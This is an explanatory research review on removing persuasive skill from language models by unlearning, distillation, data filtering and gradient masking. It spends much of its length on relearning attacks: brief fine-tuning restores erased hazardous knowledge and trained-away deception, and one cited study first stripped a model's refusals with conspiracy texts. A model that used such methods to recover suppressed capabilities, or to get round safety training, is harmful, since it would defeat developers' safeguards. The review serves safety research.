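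Teaching often requires persuasion too. A pupil may believe that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. Galileo answered this belief by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. If the pupil were right, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. The argument explains the physics by changing the pupil's mind, and it is hard to see how a model could still explain with it after losing the ability to persuade with it.

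Summarizing a debate requires stating arguments that the writer may not share. If unlearning made the model worse at recognizing convincing arguments, its summary of the case for nuclear power might leave out the best points. If the forget set contained more essays from one political party, the model might also become worse at presenting that party's views than other views, and a developer could easily mistake this for deliberate bias.

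Unlearning persuasion could also damage reviews and fiction. A film review that doesn't justify its verdict is little more than a plot summary, and a courtroom drama needs a closing speech that could plausibly sway a jury.

Recipes, meeting minutes and computer code seem much less at risk because they rarely have to convince anyone. But unlearning persuasion might also damage abilities that seem unrelated to it, just as unlearning deception made models ignore harmless system prompts.

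All of this is inference, because the audit counted techniques in unaltered models and doesn't show what the models would write without those techniques.

### Could plain prose survive?

Research suggests that plain informative writing could survive a narrow update. Pauli and colleagues found that models can already tone down a persuasive text when asked, so something inside them must distinguish persuasive writing from plain writing. LOCUS could remove much of a model's knowledge of hazardous biology with little effect on its knowledge of cybersecurity. Tang and Khanna's PACT avoided most of the side effects of unlearning deception.

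A developer could also target something narrower, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Bus timetables and explanations of photosynthesis don't need either, and most advice would be better without them.

A narrow update would also leave intact the model's ability to select and explain facts, so the model might remain almost as persuasive as before. Broader updates tend to do more damage to other abilities. In one test of LOCUS on Qwen, editing 5 percent of the selected weights instead of 1 percent lowered accuracy on WMDP by a further 2.4 points, but it also cut retained performance from 96.1 to 91.8 percent. The model therefore seems most likely to keep its ability to write plain prose when it also keeps most of its persuasive skill.

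A developer could get an early indication of the damage by measuring the overlap before unlearning. This would take pairs of persuasive and neutral texts and a varied sample of explanations, advice and fiction. The stage of LOCUS that estimates the directions took about seven minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B. An overlap near 0.9 would be a strong warning against going ahead. The developer would still need to test the model's writing even if the overlap were a more encouraging 0.2 or so.

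## Would the skill return after brief retraining?

The skill would probably return, although no one appears to have tested this by unlearning persuasion and then retraining the model. Researchers have run this test on hazardous biology, invented authors, Korean and multiplication, and the lost ability usually comes back quickly after ordinary unlearning. More durable methods either rebuild much of the model or keep the unwanted material out of it from the start. A quick return would be harder to interpret for persuasion than for facts, because a model that still knows its subject and writes well might soon learn to persuade even if the old skill had gone completely.

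### Early results with facts

Retraining a model on the exact answers it has lost proves little, because any model can learn answers it is shown. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore retrained models on related text that left the answers out. The models had unlearned the hazardous knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. They picked 15 of the benchmark's questions and had GPT write general paragraphs from public articles on the same subjects. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In one case, the average rating was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after retraining on these paragraphs, close to its level before unlearning.

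Another model, which had unlearned the Harry Potter books, could name Hermione Granger again after retraining on passages that never mentioned her. Attempts of this kind succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier. Retraining only partly reversed unlearning done with RMU. It easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

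An attacker may not need the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service. A developer who offered this for a private model would take on some of the risk of publishing its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, estimated how much knowledge unlearning hides rather than removes. They retrained unlearned models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others that can't be inferred from the first set, such as the years of unrelated events. With all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, accuracy on facts from the models' original training recovered to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

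Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to erase, and two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. Models pick up persuasion in their original training, so the 88 percent figure is probably the better guide. Newer methods haven't done much better. Brief fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that LOCUS had removed, and ten examples brought back most of the deception that Tang and Khanna had trained away.

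### Resistance or collapse?

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the same way and measured how much accuracy on WMDP they regained.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | Three little-known methods | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working | RMU, NPO, DPO and two variants | 5.9 to 30.2 |
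| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0 to 1.2 |

The model regained 27.4 points after RMU. Gradient ascent appears far more durable in the last column, but it had also ruined the model's performance on general knowledge. The researchers detected this damage by measuring how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight before and after unlearning. On Wikipedia text, these sensitivities shifted by 0.24 percent after RMU and by about 15 percent after gradient ascent.

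An experiment on persuasion could easily produce the same false success. If an unlearned model still failed to persuade anyone after retraining on good speeches, it might be because it could no longer write. The developer would have to test its informative writing again after the retraining, and compare its results on both persuasion and informative writing with the original model's.

### Why does forgotten material return so quickly?

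Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the problem to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and retraining then reverses those changes, often by more than 90 percent. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is

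$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a shared direction and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, retraining has reversed 99 percent of the change along the shared direction but only 5 percent along the minor one.

The team then designed an unlearning method that works mainly on minor directions. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6 percent on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. RMU lowered this to 28.7 percent, but retraining brought it back to 54.6 percent. Without rebuilding the model, the most durable combination of methods lowered the score to 25.9 percent with almost no loss on MMLU, and retraining raised it only to 31.6 percent.

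Unlearning might not remove persuasive skill for long, because much of the skill could lie in directions within the model that persuasive and explanatory texts share. A method that avoided those directions would leave that part of the skill intact, and brief retraining would probably reverse the effects of a method that changed them.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) looks at weights instead of activations. In a training step, the change to a weight depends partly on the size of the activation that feeds into it. If that activation is near zero on ordinary text, training on ordinary text will hardly move the weight, so an edit to it will survive, but edits to weights that are also active on ordinary text won't. Across 30 unlearned models, a score built on this idea predicted relearning much better than the total distance the weights had moved.

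The team's own method deletes weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. When tested on a model with about a billion weights, it allowed far less relearning than RMU. However, the model's other abilities scored 0.384 before retraining, compared with 0.596 for a model that had never seen the forgotten material. This trade-off would probably be worse for persuasion, because few weights are likely to matter for writing a campaign speech but not for writing an explanation.

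Unlearning methods often miss the weights that hold what they are meant to remove, even when such weights exist. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two models. Current unlearning methods mostly changed other weights, and the details resurfaced under attack. A simple gradient method erased the details durably when the team directed it at the right weights, but nobody knows which weights, if any, hold persuasive skill.

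*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that harmless text can restore lost knowledge more because it shares sentence structure with the forget set than because it shares topics. It reports that breaking up the rigid structure of the forget set made unlearning last longer. If the forget set consisted of persuasive essays that all opened with a question and closed with a call to action, retraining on harmless text with the same structure might bring the skill back.

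### A model that matched the oracle and still relearned faster

The ideal in unlearning research is often an oracle model, which is trained from the start without the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether a model that behaves exactly like an oracle has really lost the unwanted ability.

They first tried to remove Korean. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained and its outputs showed no more skill in Korean than the oracle's.

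The team then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The result was the same for arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

The team also trained a third model to copy the oracle, starting from random weights. It matched the oracle's outputs too, but it learned Korean and multiplication about as slowly as the oracle. The other copy had started from weights that already held the skill, and training on the oracle's outputs had not removed it.

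A trial with human readers would therefore not be enough to show that a model had lost its persuasive skill. Even if its essays changed readers' opinions no more than an oracle's would, its weights could still retain enough of the skill for brief retraining to restore it.

### Distillation into a fresh network

The third model suggests a possible remedy called distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. Developers already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Lee and colleagues first trained a model to unlearn Korean or multiplication with an ordinary method, then distilled it into a network that started with random weights. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly than the model it copied, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

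The result of distillation depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model solving 62 percent of the problems it was meant to keep solving and 6.8 percent of those it was meant to forget. A method that trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on the forget set did better, leaving it solving 80 percent and 1.3 percent respectively. Distillation after RMU produced a model less resistant to retraining than distillation after this method, but more resistant than RMU alone.

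Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairs the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{perturbed} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{suppressed}$ denotes the weights after ordinary unlearning, and $N$ denotes random numbers like those used to initialize a new network. The developer chooses how much of the old model to give up ($\alpha$) and how strong the noise is ($\beta$).

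With $\alpha$ at 0.6, $\beta$ at 0.1 and a random number of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, since the noise adds only 0.012. If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the model starts again from random weights.

The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged, unlearned one until it recovers at least 95 percent of its performance on the retained abilities, or until it has gone once through the training data. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair longer. For Korean, the benefit grew roughly in step with the amount of computing, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while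 using 60 to 80 percent of the computing and requiring labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

That is still a lot of computing for a leading commercial model. A developer that already planned to distill the model would need much less extra computing, because only the unlearning step would be new.

UNDO did less well on a realistic target, removing the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as Google's original training.

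Distillation passes on whatever the unlearned model still does. If a model no longer produces Korean, its copy has almost nothing from which to learn the language. But a model that has unlearned persuasive rhetoric would presumably still choose relevant facts and give reasons, and its copy would learn to do so too. If these behaviors make up most of the skill, as the British experiments suggest, distillation would reproduce most of it.

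### Keeping a skill out during training

Another approach is to stop the model from ever learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier defences, which developers apply after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

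The filter starts with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model drew from WMDP's forget set. The strict version removes any document with two or more of these terms, which eliminated 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The gentler version instead sends those documents to a classifier that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A model trained without persuasive text might likewise imitate three good speeches that a user pasted in. None of the defences the team tested, alone or combined, withstood attacks that used both retraining and retrieved documents.

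*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that lets the model read unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to a small, reserved share of the weights. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights. Text labelled as safe trains the model with those weights switched off, and unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

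Missed labels do less harm with this method than with filtering, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text about the target tends to change them too. The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology from the model. The table shows how much biology text each version then needed in retraining to match a normally trained model.

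| Method | Biology text needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU after normal training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

Masking raised the computing needed for general knowledge by 6 percent. The model was tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain how the method would perform on a large one. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the target leaked into the other weights in larger models, which is mildly encouraging.

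### What someone would have to label

All these methods need someone to identify the unwanted material, but they differ in how much must be identified. UNDO needs only a small sample of good examples. Filtering needs a decision about every document, so it depends on an automatic filter that someone must first build and check. Masking needs clear examples of unwanted and safe text and can leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

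The labels were poor even though biology is a favourable subject for this. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44 percent when set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, meaning that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Filtering by a list of terms would hardly work for persuasion, because persuasion has no distinctive vocabulary, and inconsistent labels would weaken a classifier. A filter for a narrow genre such as fundraising letters might be feasible, since PersuasionForGood's annotators agreed well with each other.

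A general filter would also need a rule for mixed documents, such as a hotel website that gives the distance to the station alongside a sales pitch. The model would learn the pitch if the page were kept, but removing the page would lose the facts as well. Volume would be another problem, since persuasive text may well make up more of the web than the 8 percent of documents that the strict biology filter removed.

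Masking would tolerate missed labels better, but it could also remove knowledge unrelated to persuasion, because text labelled as persuasive can train only the weights that the developer later deletes. If a newspaper's editorials on a carbon tax all carried that label, the model would lose what it had learned from them about the tax as well as the rhetoric. So far, masking has worked on Spanish and biology, which look very different from the surrounding text. Reserved weights might not specialise as well in persuasion.

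UNDO is the most practical of the three for persuasion because it needs little labelled data. But a small forget set has to cover the whole skill, and the distillation can't correct whatever the set leaves out.

### Training a model to be more persuasive

Dalmiere and colleagues ran the closest thing to a relearning experiment on persuasion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in stages and tested the resulting models on 835 Americans. Participants rated their agreement with positions on ten political issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, before and after reading a text on each issue. The models tailored their texts to each reader's background and values, while the neutral text was the same for everyone.

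| Source of the texts | Participants | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, then on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, then with preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |

Supervised training on persuasive arguments raised the average change by about 0.076, or 0.30 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Preference optimization, which taught the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, added only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, although a modest benefit is still possible. It used arguments from the same collection as supervised training, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

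The model had never unlearned anything, so this was not relearning. The team had also first trained away its refusals with web pages promoting conspiracy theories, and the gain of 0.30 is relative to that altered model. Some of the gain may reflect a change of format, since the conspiracy stage taught the model to write web pages and the next stage taught it to write short arguments for a stated claim.

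The GPT-4 result is also puzzling. The model's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, although it had a persuasive prompt and the same personal details as the other models. In the British experiments, by contrast, even a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions. The study measured attitudes immediately after reading, and the team did not preregister it.

Other evidence on training is mixed. In the British experiments, fine-tuning did not clearly make models more persuasive, but using a reward model to choose among a small model's replies did. Still, if training on a collection of good arguments can make an intact model more persuasive, it would probably help an unlearned model too. How much and how quickly the unlearned model would improve is unknown.

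### Relearning or learning anew?

Suppose a model moves opinions by 9 points, unlearning cuts this to 3, and training on 500 persuasive essays raises it to 8. The skill may have stayed in the weights after unlearning, and the essays may have made it usable again. Or unlearning may have removed the skill, and the model may have built a new one using its remaining knowledge of the subject, fluent English and sense of what readers care about.

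Whether retraining uncovered a hidden skill or taught it anew matters to the developer, but not to someone who wants a persuasive model, because 500 essays are cheap either way. If the skill was only hidden, a better unlearning method might make it much harder to recover. If the model learned it anew, no method that leaves the other abilities intact can do much to prevent that, and the developer might do better to spend the effort elsewhere.

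Relearning speed alone can't show whether unlearning removed the skill. Deeb and Roger make this objection to earlier work on unlearning facts, since without a baseline nobody can say how many steps would count as fast. An oracle, meaning a model that never learned to persuade, provides that baseline. If the oracle also went from 3 to 8 points after 500 essays, the unlearning had removed the skill, but if it needed 5,000, most of the skill had survived.

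Such comparisons give clear answers for knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to learn biology, while the RMU model needed 13 million, so it must have retained much of its knowledge of biology. Chen and colleagues gave two versions of a small model the same retraining on invented authors. One version had unlearned some of the authors with RMU, and the other had never seen those authors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how readily a model reproduces forgotten answers, the first version gained 0.420 on average and the second gained 0.008.

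The gap is wide partly because facts are arbitrary. An oracle can't infer an invented author's birthplace from its general abilities, so it has to be trained on that fact. An oracle for persuasion could derive much of the skill from its other abilities, and might learn nearly as fast as a model in which the skill was only hidden. If so, a trial with human readers would need thousands of participants to tell the two apart.

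Unlearning also offers only limited protection against new learning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had never seen facts about 20 invented authors. The researchers applied one of two unlearning methods, NPO or RMU, to a few of those facts, then trained the model on others. Both methods suppressed the model's answers but left it able to learn. With training, its score on the new facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

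The team's alternative finds the parts of the network that change most when a copy of the model is trained on the forbidden subject, and makes those parts hard to train. In their tests, models treated this way resisted learning the subject better than those treated with existing unlearning methods. For persuasion, the parts made hard to train might be the ones a customer needs to change when fine-tuning the model to write in a company's style.

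### Why an oracle for persuasion is hard to build

An oracle is harder to build for persuasion than for Korean, because a filter can recognise Korean by its script, but nobody has the persuasion filter described earlier. Mistakes in such a filter would bias the comparison in one direction or the other.

A lenient filter would leave enough persuasion in the training data for the oracle to learn part of the skill. The oracle would then improve quickly in retraining, and an unlearned model that improved at the same speed would seem to have lost the skill when it hadn't. A strict filter would also remove much of the material about politics, products and people that the oracle needs. Without that material the oracle would learn to persuade slowly, and the unlearned model would seem to have kept the skill even if unlearning had removed it.

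The main test that Deeb and Roger use in place of an oracle doesn't work for persuasion either. It relies on learning one set of facts not helping a model infer another, and they acknowledge that a capability such as coding would be hard to split in the same way. Persuasion has the same problem, because a model that practises arguing for lower bus fares will also get better at arguing for free school meals.

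A developer could make a weaker comparison by adding persuasive skill to a model through fine-tuning, as Dalmiere and colleagues did, then unlearning the addition and retraining. The model from before the fine-tuning would be an exact oracle for the added skill. But skills added late may be easier to erase than those from the original training, as the added facts were, so a good result might overstate how well unlearning works on the original skills.

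Another option is to build an oracle for one device, such as false urgency. Phrases like "only two left" and "offer ends tonight" are common enough to study and distinctive enough to filter, and removing them would take little other knowledge from the model. This would not test the choice of facts, which probably matters more.

A developer could also retrain the unlearned model on text that could hardly teach persuasion, such as recipes or computer code. If the model's arguments became convincing again, the skill must have survived the unlearning, and the developer could conclude this without an oracle. If they didn't, the test would show little, because unrelated text often fails to restore what a model has unlearned. When Hu and colleagues tried to restore a pair of names that a model had unlearned, retraining on closely related text worked every time, but retraining on gibberish worked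 only 9 percent of the time.
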